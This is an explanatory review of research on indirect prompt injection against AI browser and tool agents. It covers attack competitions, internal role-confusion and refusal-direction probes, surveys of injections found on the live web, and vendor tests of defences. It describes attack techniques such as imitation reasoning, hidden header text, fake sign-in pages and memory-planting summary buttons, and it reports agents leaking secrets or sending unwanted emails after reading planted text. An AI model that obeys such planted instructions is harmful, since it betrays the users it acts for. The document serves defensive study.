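In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) invited the public to devise attacks, with $40,000 in prizes, whereas a benchmark's attacks come from a handful of researchers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Only 8 of the 41 scenarios had agents working on screens, mostly simple web pages such as booking systems and moderation dashboards. The rest involved tools or programming.

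An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final answer didn't reveal the attack. A program checked the action, and a model judged the answer. This measure of stealth differs from WebTrap's because it depends on what the assistant tells the user. An attack isn't stealthy if the answer mentions the attacker's instruction, even if the assistant finishes the task.

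Attacks succeeded 3.13% of the time in the screen-based scenarios. Across all scenarios, the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was especially vulnerable in the screen-based scenarios, at 16.2%. Opus was also more vulnerable there than with ordinary tools, at 1.1% compared with 0.6%.

These percentages look tiny beside SOPBench's, but they answer a different question. The competition's denominator includes every attempt by every participant, beginners' bad ideas and all, whereas Wang and colleagues used a type of attack already known to work well. The same competition data can also produce much larger numbers:

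| What counts as success | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt produces the harmful action and hides it | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| An attempt produces the harmful action, hidden or not | about 2% | about 16% |
| A scenario falls to at least one attempt | 35% | 100% |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported success rates near 100% across many models in an earlier contest. The difference between that figure and 8.5% doesn't establish that agents became far safer in a few months, because Gemini could have either figure in the newer contest, depending on which row of the results is used.

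Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Participants did have that information, but a skilled attacker might still do better than the average of 464 people, a few of whom contributed a disproportionate share of the successes.

More capable models were not clearly easier to hijack. Attack success had a weak negative correlation with scores on a hard science test, but this could have been due to chance. A model's family mattered more, presumably because developers train their models differently.

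### Why a refusal score misses the failure

In BrowserART, the user's own request was harmful, so an agent was right to refuse. Refusal is a poor measure when a web page carries the instructions. An assistant that refuses to answer a forum post because the page contains an odd instruction has let the attacker disrupt the user's work. The right response is to answer the post and ignore the instruction, which would not count as a refusal.

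The requested act is also often as ordinary as forwarding the shopkeeper's invoice. In one of the competition's scenarios, the agent was supposed to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary. One attacker's goal in WASP is to get a supposed colleague added to a project.

Refusal training catches some of the cruder cases. Syros and colleagues found that GPT-4o often disengaged when an instruction used openly destructive words such as "delete", and that it hesitated when told directly to reveal login details. But when a fake sign-in page appeared to be a step in the user's task, it entered the username and password in four runs out of five. Typing a password into a sign-in page is normal behaviour for an assistant, so the act itself would not have triggered a refusal.

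The victim is usually the user, but some of the attacks in WASP are meant to make the assistant insult other people on the forum from the user's account. *Who Pays the Price?* criticises existing benchmarks for measuring whether an injection is technically feasible while overlooking how its harm falls on different people.

### Imitation sites and fixed lists of attacks

Researchers use imitation sites so that their experiments do not delete real accounts, but agents may behave differently on them. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their test with saved copies of real pages, and BrowserOS still leaked the data in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the page and the model. The attacks therefore probably did not work because the sites looked artificial.

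The tests largely assume that the assistant will see the planted text. On MUZZLE's forum, new posts dropped out of view so quickly that the agent never saw some of them. A real attacker has to get past moderators and compete with a large volume of other material, and also needs a user whose assistant visits the page. The success rates above don't account for these obstacles, so they don't measure how likely a given user is to be hijacked.

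A fixed list of attacks can also miss a model's vulnerabilities. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and tried them on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had succeeded against Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A developer who tested Opus only with the Qwen attacks would have measured a success rate of zero, even though participants had successfully attacked Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios. The researchers have kept most of the successful wordings private and plan to repeat the contest with new scenarios, because a published list goes out of date as models and attacks change.

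## What measurements inside models show

The experiments so far recorded what assistants did, which doesn't explain why a model follows instructions in a stranger's text. The model might not detect that the text came from a web page, or it might detect the source and follow the instructions anyway. The assistant forwards the email in both cases, so researchers distinguish them by examining the numbers a model computes as it reads.

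Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking more by how text sounds than by its role label. On their account, when a command in a tool's output sounds like a user's, the model mistakes its source and gives it a user's authority. They call this role confusion.

### How a role probe works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. The activations reflect the surrounding text as well as the token itself. If a model keeps track of roles, a token labelled as user text should have different activations from the same token labelled as tool output.

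A role probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect this difference. To train one, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each one under each of five labels: system (the developer's), user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and tool. They also added filler so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its label. Because the wording was identical under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. In ordinary conversations, user text normally has both a user label and a user's way of writing, so a probe trained on them could learn either.

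For a token with activations *h*, the probe gives role *r* the probability

*P*(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ),

where the sum runs over all the roles and training sets the weights *w* and constants *b*. The probe is linear, meaning that it only adds up weighted activations for each role before converting the totals into probabilities. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness", and they name the other scores in the same way.

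Researchers first tested the probe on a correctly labelled conversation about growing tomatoes, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The reasoning score averaged 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. The probe had not been trained on conversations, so this was a fair check that it worked.

The reasoning still scored 83% after they removed every label, though a probe that detects labels should have found nothing. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the same passages scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. In this model, a reasoning style evidently produces much the same activations as a reasoning label, and the style has more effect than the label when the two conflict.

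### User text under a tool's label

Page injection involves a different conflict, in which text has the style of a user but the label of a tool. Ye and colleagues tested this conflict on 200 conversations and four open-weight models. The table gives average scores for text that users wrote.

| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under the tool label | Tool score under the tool label |
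|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness under the tool label was 76% to 88%, only 3 to 12 points lower than under the correct label. It would have been close to zero if labels determined the role. These figures are average probabilities from the probe, not the share of messages the models would have obeyed.

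The test may also exaggerate the confusion on a typical web page, because it placed entire conversations under the tool label. In 100 attacks on an agent, with the command placed inside the code of a Wikipedia page, the command scored an average of 51% as user text and 33% as tool text. That is still a serious error, but the label or the surrounding page seems to have had more influence than in the test.

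For the developer's text, position seems to matter more than the label. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start registered as the developer's whether or not it had the system label, and a correctly labelled system prompt inserted 100 tokens into a conversation scored only about 5%. This would rarely cause trouble in a browser assistant, because harnesses usually put the developer's instructions first. But it suggests that those instructions get much of their authority from their position.

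### From measured confusion to behaviour

Ye and colleagues tested whether a misleading pattern of activations affects what the model does. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-20b and read web pages through a command line, not a browser. The user asked it to summarize a page that contained a command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same and varied only the text around it, using 212 framings, some of which made claims about the command's source.

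They ran 1,000 attempts and measured the Userness of the command itself. The success rate was 2% in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The probe's score comes from the input alone, so it was available before the model began responding.

Some framings may have been more persuasive and raised Userness as a side effect. The researchers checked this with a statistical model that controlled for the role each framing claimed. Userness still predicted success, and a rise of 10 percentage points multiplied the estimated odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.6).

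In their other test, the researchers used their own diagnostic attack, which adds imitations of the model's reasoning to a user's message or a web page. They tried it in chat on six OpenAI models, with 313 harmful requests. The models resisted almost all plain requests and standard jailbreaks, but the diagnostic attack succeeded about 60% of the time. When another model rewrote the imitations to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

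Imitations that gave absurd reasons for complying worked about as well as those that gave plausible ones (60% and 63%). In gpt-oss-20b, the imitations averaged 79% on the reasoning score, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten versions.

Ye and colleagues report in a write-up for general readers that the leading closed models now mostly resist this attack. They think these models have learned to distrust text that resembles their own reasoning, and still don't perceive roles correctly. This explanation could be true, but it remains a guess based on the models' behaviour, because nobody outside the companies can run a role probe on a closed model.

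### Where jailbreaks and page injections overlap

The diagnostic attack also worked through web pages. Agents obeyed an ordinary planted command in 0% to 2% of attempts, except for gpt-oss-20b, which obeyed in 26%. When the page also contained imitation reasoning, every model tested obeyed in 56% to 70% of attempts. The chat version is a jailbreak and the page version is redirection by a stranger, but the same mistake about who is speaking seems to explain both.

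Many other jailbreaks probably don't need role confusion. Ye and colleagues say that jailbreaking is the broader class, and they study only jailbreaks that impersonate a more trusted role. Someone who presents a harmful request as a scene in a novel isn't impersonating anyone. The model can correctly attribute every word to the user and still write the scene. Some redirection may not need role confusion either. In BioShocking, the user's request to play the game gave the page some authority even if the model knew where the instructions came from.

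### The refusal direction

The best-known internal measurement of refusal came two years earlier. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, then took the difference:

*r* = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests).

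This difference, *r*, is a direction in the space of activations. When the researchers removed the part of every activation that lay along *r*, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added *r* to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused those too. One model refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Editing activations requires access to the model's files, which users of commercial assistants don't have, but wording can have a similar effect. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that an optimised string suppressed the refusal direction until harmful requests looked much like harmless ones on this measure. The components that normally contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the harmful request to the string. This shows one way a jailbreak can work, but a test of one string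 on one model can't establish that jailbreaks usually work this way.

Later research has revised the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several independent directions that control it. The paper also found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories, including refusals of unsafe requests, unanswerable questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The categories had distinct directions, but adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model phrased its refusal.

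The original finding still holds in a narrower form. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested two small models in October. One direction was enough to turn safety refusals on and off in these models, although several different directions worked about equally well. Even five directions together could not fully control refusals unrelated to safety, such as those of a model instructed to refuse everything.

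The refusal direction is found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, whereas a role probe concerns who is speaking. A planted request to forward an invoice reads like a harmless request, so it presumably activates the refusal direction only weakly, and an attacker would have no refusal to suppress. This is an inference, since Arditi and colleagues didn't measure planted commands, but it fits the earlier experiments, in which GPT-4o often disengaged from openly destructive instructions but typed a password into a fake sign-in page.

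### Correlation and cause

The evidence that the refusal direction affects behaviour is stronger than the evidence that role confusion does. Arditi and colleagues changed the model's activations without changing the text, and its behaviour changed. Ye and colleagues rewrote the text and showed that style affects whether attacks succeed. But the rewriting may also have removed other cues that encouraged the model to comply, so the role score could have fallen without being the reason the attacks failed.

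The evidence also covers fewer models than the paper's general language suggests. The probe results come from four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Only two were among the six models attacked in chat, and the link between measured confusion and attack success comes from gpt-oss-20b alone. Ye and colleagues note that this model separates all the roles unusually well, while in many models a linear probe can't cleanly pick out the reasoning role. Willison (2026) read the paper as confirming that models cannot reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. Results from four models can't establish that for all models, though they give little reason to trust labels in models that nobody has probed.

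To test causation directly, researchers have to edit the role signal. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in October in *Readable Before Actionable*, using models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They defined role a little differently, as whether a command is an instruction or material to work on. For example, "calculate 24 plus 76" could be the prompt's request or part of a note the model is asked to summarise.

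Researchers could distinguish instructions from data by applying a classifier to a model's activations. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random instruction above a random piece of data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored about 0.92 in two models, even after they reversed the link between a text's role (instruction or data) and quotation marks that had held in training.

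Editing the role signal had mixed effects. In one test, the researchers took the part of one prompt's activations that lay along the role direction and put it into another prompt's activations. In the later layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, this changed which of two tools the model chose in 82% to 98% of cases. In earlier layers it never did, although role was already readable in some of those layers. But both prompts were genuine requests, one for the weather and one for a sum, so the transferred part evidently carries more than role.

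Yu and colleagues tested attacks on the Slack messaging tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time without edits. Edits along the general role direction left the rate about the same, but edits along a direction fitted to the difference between successful and failed attacks lowered it to 21.2%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was similarly 32.5% without edits, 31.6% with the general direction and 19.5% with the fitted one.

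The models were smaller and the role direction came from a different contrast, so this doesn't refute Ye and colleagues. It does show that a signal that is easy to read can still be the wrong one to change. Role confusion predicts success well in gpt-oss-20b, but whether it causes that success is still unknown.

### Attacks compared with harmless text

A high role score on an attack would mean little if harmless documents scored just as high. In October, Gupta and Tembey (2026) made this comparison for five internal signals in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They gave two open-weight models 2,000 attacks each and 1,000 harmless texts in the same template, with a trusted task followed by outside content. They calculated AUROC separately for attacks that the model followed and attacks that it didn't, comparing both groups with the same harmless texts.

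| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving from the task to the outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe for exposure to an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attack-related concepts in the activations | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
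| Probe for the presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe distinguished successful attacks from harmless text better than it distinguished failed ones, as role confusion predicts. The difference was large in Qwen and small in Gemma. In both models, though, the attention measure distinguished successful attacks better than the role probe did. This resembles the case of the optimised string that drew attention away from a harmful request.

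Gupta and Tembey's experiment does not replicate the original result, because they placed the outside text in the user's message instead of a tool's output and measured how much it registered as the developer's text rather than the user's. They had also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that presented the planted instruction as authoritative, which could raise that score. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. Qwen showed the larger difference, so the strengthened versions can't fully explain it.

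Gupta and Tembey suggest that the last two signals in the table detect that a model has recognised an attack, while the first three detect that the attack is influencing its response. A blatant attack would be easy both to recognise and to reject, which would explain why the last two did better on failed attacks. But the exposure probe doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was also trained to detect the presence of an injection, yet it did better on successful attacks. The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, so some of the gaps may reflect the wording more than how the model processed it.

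A model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 steps at which an agent had met an injection and a probe had detected it in the model's activations. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but then took an action that did nothing to guard against it. Better perception of roles might not have prevented these failures, because the model had already noticed that something was wrong.

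## What has been found on the live web

Brave, LayerX and the other researchers planted their own text and chose their own targets. To find out what people outside these experiments are doing, several groups have searched web pages, links in email and security companies' records for text aimed at AI models. These searches count attempts but don't show how many users were harmed, because you can't tell from a page whether any assistant obeyed the text on it.

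### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

The largest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program looked for 3,963 phrases typical of known attacks, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. Reviewers then removed matches that only discussed prompt injection, as tutorials and news articles do. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

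That is about one page in 124,000. Site operators put 81% of the injections on their own sites, and another 18% were in material customers had supplied to a platform, such as job adverts. Only 220 were in comments and other user posts, where Brave's attack on Comet and WASP's attacks were placed. Common Crawl contains little social media, so it probably understates this last group.

Khodayari and colleagues also searched two services that scan internet-connected computers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They sorted these by aim and assigned some more than one aim, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

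| Apparent aim | Injections | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a business, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 0.1% |

Most people who wrote these injections seem to have been targeting scrapers, programs that collect web text in bulk, rather than browser assistants. Many of the injections are older than Comet and Atlas. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of the Common Crawl pages, from about October 2024, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection.

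Just over half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but the browser doesn't display. An assistant that works from screenshots or the accessibility tree would never receive them.

Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given plain text, which lacks the markup that shows a passage was hidden. Some of the low rates for other formats were due to errors rather than resistance, because long pages exceeded some models' limits. In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

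Multiplying the two rates suggests that an assistant summarising random pages would follow a planted instruction roughly once in 8 million pages, usually producing junk text. But people don't visit pages at random, and attackers can try to attract visitors. The models in the test could also only write summaries, so the results don't show how often an assistant would go on to click or send something.

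### What a list of phrases misses

Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task. They take this as a sign that attackers prefer direct commands to subtle persuasion. But they had searched for phrases that replace the model's task, so they were certain to find mostly direct commands. They describe their count as a lower bound that leaves out implicit, disguised and non-English injections, as well as text inside images. It also leaves out sites that show an injection only to AI visitors and a harmless page to everyone else.

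A study of job applications suggests that such a search could miss many injections. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined about 200,000 résumés collected over several years by hireEZ, a recruiting company. Using detectors built for résumés, they found hidden injections in about 1%, with a noticeable rise over the past one to two years. More than 90% of these injections contained no explicit instruction, so a search for commands would have missed them.

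The same proportion may not hold for web pages, since applicants want a favourable judgement while many site operators want scrapers to stop. But one résumé in 100 is a far higher rate than one page in 124,000, and the difference in detectors probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Applicants know that an AI system may read their résumé and what they stand to gain if it rates them well, while people who write web pages usually know neither.

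### Two percentages from Unit 42

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published another survey in March 2026. The survey used data from the company's own security systems and described twelve cases in detail. It did not include the number of pages or injections found, or the period covered. Two of its percentages are easy to misread.

Visible plain text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods Unit 42 recorded, which also included invisible lettering and text hidden in a page's code. This isn't a share of pages, because about a quarter of the pages had more than one injection and a single scam advertisement had 24. It also doesn't measure how often the injections succeeded.

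Khodayari and colleagues classed only 236 of their 15,387 injections (1.5%) as visible. Part of the difference from Unit 42's figure comes from HTTP headers, which aren't among Unit 42's delivery methods. The two groups also seem to define "visible" differently. Unit 42 counted text in a page's footer as visible. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if it fell outside the visible part of the window, which may include footers that a reader could scroll to, or if its contrast with the background was below a standard accessibility threshold. Pale grey text can fail that test and still be readable. The share of injections that a person could see is therefore probably higher than 1.5%, but Unit 42's figure can't be used to work out how much higher.

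The second percentage, 85.2%, is the share of jailbreak methods that relied on social engineering. Unit 42 uses "jailbreak methods" to mean the ways attackers phrase an injection to get past a model's safeguards. The social engineering category is very broad. It covers false claims of authority and role-play, but Unit 42 also applied it to all twelve of its cases, including a bare command to print one word millions of times. The figure mostly means that attackers wrote in ordinary language instead of using codes or invisible characters, not that 85% of them told the model a persuasive story.

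Unit 42 also rated each case by the harm it would do if it worked. A hidden one-line command to delete a database got the highest rating, "critical", although most assistants that read the page would have no access to a database. Unit 42 found that the aim was irrelevant output in 28.6% of cases, data destruction in 14.2% and unauthorised transactions in 6.2%.

### Pranks, fraud and theft

Google ran its own search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It matched common phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage fitted the rest of its page, and had people check what remained. The injections included pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests to add useful context to summaries, promotion aimed at search rankings, and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading.

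Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were simple. It saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025. Some pages contained commands to delete the files of anyone using an assistant, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. Most of these pages seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious injections rose by 32%. Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google found the category to be small, and a 32% rise does not make it large. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, which is fair about the pace but overstates how common the traps are.

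A few people have clearly tried to make money. The scam advertisement with 24 injections sold supposed military glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. Its hidden text was meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 called it the first reported attack of its kind, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real reviewing system. Other pages in Unit 42's survey told assistants to make a donation, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a payment account.

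Zscaler, another security company, documented two live campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One was a payment scam disguised as software documentation, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results so that assistants would be more likely to find them. The campaigns are therefore more worrying than a hidden joke on a personal blog, even if there are few of them.

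Forcepoint, also a security company, found ten injections aimed at fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys, among other things. One of its researchers, Mayur Sewani, said that the impact depends on the assistant's privileges and that an assistant "that can only summarize is low-risk" (Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*). That is true of theft and unwanted purchases, but an assistant that only summarises can still give the user a misleading summary, which is all that many of the promotional injections are meant to produce.

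### "Summarise with AI" buttons

The clearest commercial use of crafted wording is in the links behind "Summarise with AI" buttons. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were adding instructions to these buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarise the page, and then to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. If the assistant keeps memories between conversations, the instruction could influence its answers weeks later.

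Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI services that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools create buttons that carry such prompts, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get a site cited more often in AI answers.

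These figures count distinct prompts, not clicks or altered memories. The search would have missed any button whose link nobody sent by email, and it might have missed prompts that avoided words such as "remember". Microsoft gives no success rate, but writes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier reports in its own Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who picks a supplier because of a biased recommendation, are hypothetical.

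The company is using the same convenience feature as CometJacking and Reprompt, here for marketing, and its words again reach the assistant labelled as the user's. The user also gets the summary they wanted, so they have little reason to suspect that anything else happened. These users never meant to ask the assistant to remember a favourite source, although that is an ordinary request.

### Borrowed jailbreak wording

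Many injections on public pages resemble chat jailbreaks, mainly old ones. Unit 42 saw claims of a special developer mode and persona jailbreaks like those from 2022 and 2023. Khodayari and colleagues found jailbreak-style language in 43% of the injections they studied and role-play in no more than 4%. They used a language model to label the techniques and had people check the labels.

How closely an injection resembles a jailbreak also depends on its aim. Jailbreak-style language appeared in 46% of the injections meant to disrupt AI systems but in only 21% of those promoting something. The prompts Microsoft quoted from the summary buttons are plain requests with no jailbreak wording. People who want to break a scraper seem to copy famous attacks from the internet, which marketers don't need to do. Developers have trained models against the wording of those attacks for years, which may be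 one reason the models in Khodayari and colleagues' test rarely complied.

### Rare, or unseen?

None of the four main surveys identifies a user who lost money or data because an assistant obeyed a planted instruction. One explanation is that these attacks have earned attackers little so far. Google favours this explanation, arguing that attackers weigh cost against benefit and that, until recently, AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably even after an attacker had taken control. The simple wording of the attacks and the neglect of better published methods fit this explanation. So does the fact that injections are far more common in résumés, where the rewards are clearer.

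The other explanation is that successful attacks go unnoticed. WebTrap showed that an assistant can serve an attacker and still finish the user's task. The surveys also have the least coverage where a serious attacker would probably work. The two searches of Common Crawl don't cover private email or private documents and include little social media, and a site can hide its injection from an archive's crawler. Microsoft did examine email traffic, but only for links to AI services.

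The lack of confirmed victims means more for some kinds of harm than for others. People will probably notice and complain if their assistant sends $5,000 to a stranger, so widespread theft of this sort would be hard to miss. But they may never find out that it leaked an email or recommended the wrong accountant. The first explanation is therefore more likely for fraud through public web pages, while these surveys can't show which explanation is right for quiet data theft and biased recommendations.

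The companies that run the assistants are better placed to tell, because they can see what an assistant read and what it did next. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed injections collected mostly from pages that a deployed browser agent had read. The original wordings succeeded in only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. However, the agent's own filters had picked out those pages and would have missed any attack they didn't recognise. The public surveys are also getting old. Khodayari and colleagues' pages date from the month Atlas came out, and Google's data ends in February 2026, six months before Gemini in Chrome reached Android phones. If attackers respond to rewards, they have more reason to try now than when most of this data was collected.

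## Tests of defences, and whether jailbreak defences carry over

Defences against jailbreaks do little to protect a browser assistant from text on a page, and in one of Anthropic's recent tests a safeguard against misuse seems to have made redirection easier. Defences against page injection also do little to stop jailbreaks, because most are designed to protect the user. Both kinds of defence are hard to test, because one that stops every attack on a fixed list may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is adjusted to that defence.

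### Refusal training and content classifiers

Developers usually supplement refusal training with classifiers, which are separate models that monitor the conversation and intervene when it concerns a barred subject such as malware or biological weapons. Both defences depend on recognising prohibited content, so they are suited to jailbreaks.

Refusal training is getting better at stopping jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which an attacker could read the model's answers, change its approach and try again over several turns. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help on any try. Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models, even though OpenAI had switched off its classifiers and used attackers quite different from those in Astra's training.

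If this skill also protected against page injection, models that refuse more harmful requests should follow fewer planted instructions. Anthropic's September 2026 figures for four models don't show that pattern:

| Model | Malicious computer-use tasks refused | Browser injection attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.71% | 2.64% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.71% | 6.04% |
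| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% | 0.28% |

Sonnet 5 refused the fewest harmful tasks and was the hardest to redirect. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 refused equally often, but page attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Fable 5 as against Fable 5.1. The refusal rates for both Fable models come from their Mythos versions, which have looser safeguards. Results from four models made by one company can't rule out a connection between refusing harmful tasks and resisting page attacks, but a model can evidently be good at one without being equally good at the other.

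Content classifiers can even weaken the defence. When Anthropic's cybersecurity or biology classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In the browser test of 1,100 attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 took over in about 11% and accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. That is a success rate of about one in six for attempts that Opus 4.8 handled, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for those that Fable 5.1 handled alone.

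Part of the gap may come from the attacks, which testers had developed on Opus 4.7, a close relative of Opus 4.8. On a separate set of attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, the switch to an older model made almost no difference (0.06% of runs with it and 0.07% without). Still, a classifier that looks for dangerous subjects cannot detect whether a weaker model is about to read an attacker's page. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

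### Training against an automated attacker

Refusal training doesn't cover a request to forward an invoice, so developers also train models on the instruction hierarchy. They expose the model to hostile instructions and teach it to continue with the user's task.

In December 2025, OpenAI described using reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent in Atlas. The attacking model wrote an injection, a simulator ran the agent against it, and the model revised the injection using a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI expected its own attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders did. OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks that had worked and released the new version to all Atlas users.

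In OpenAI's example, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, treated it as authoritative and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. It never wrote the out-of-office reply.

In this post, OpenAI doubted that prompt injection would ever be fully solved, and it gave no success rates from before and after the training. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that OpenAI again compared prompt injection to social engineering in March 2026, this time against human employees.

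TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. In September, OpenAI reported that indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 0.21% of the time, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate. But OpenAI trains against the same kind of automated attacker, so part of the gain may be specific to it.

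Sol's two rates come from different attacks, so they aren't directly comparable. But they show that a model can be almost perfect at ranking the developer's instructions above the user's and noticeably worse at ranking the user's instructions above those in a web page.

The training method carries over to jailbreaks better than the behaviour it teaches. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to write jailbreaks, and Astra resisted those better than its predecessors did. But a model that has learned to ignore commands in an email may not have learned to refuse harmful requests from its own user.

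### Recent results for browsing

Anthropic published detailed results for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The table includes its tests on screen-based computer use and coding because those tests used stronger attackers than the browser test did.

| Setting | Attacker | Tries | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Professional testers, who developed the attacks on Opus 4.7 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of tries, 10 scenarios | 0% of tries, no scenarios |
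| Computer use | Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios |
| Coding | A stronger version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of tries, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of tries, 36 scenarios |

The safeguards include probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser test, Anthropic used its auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The 2.64% applies to a setting that no customer has, because Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs the probes.

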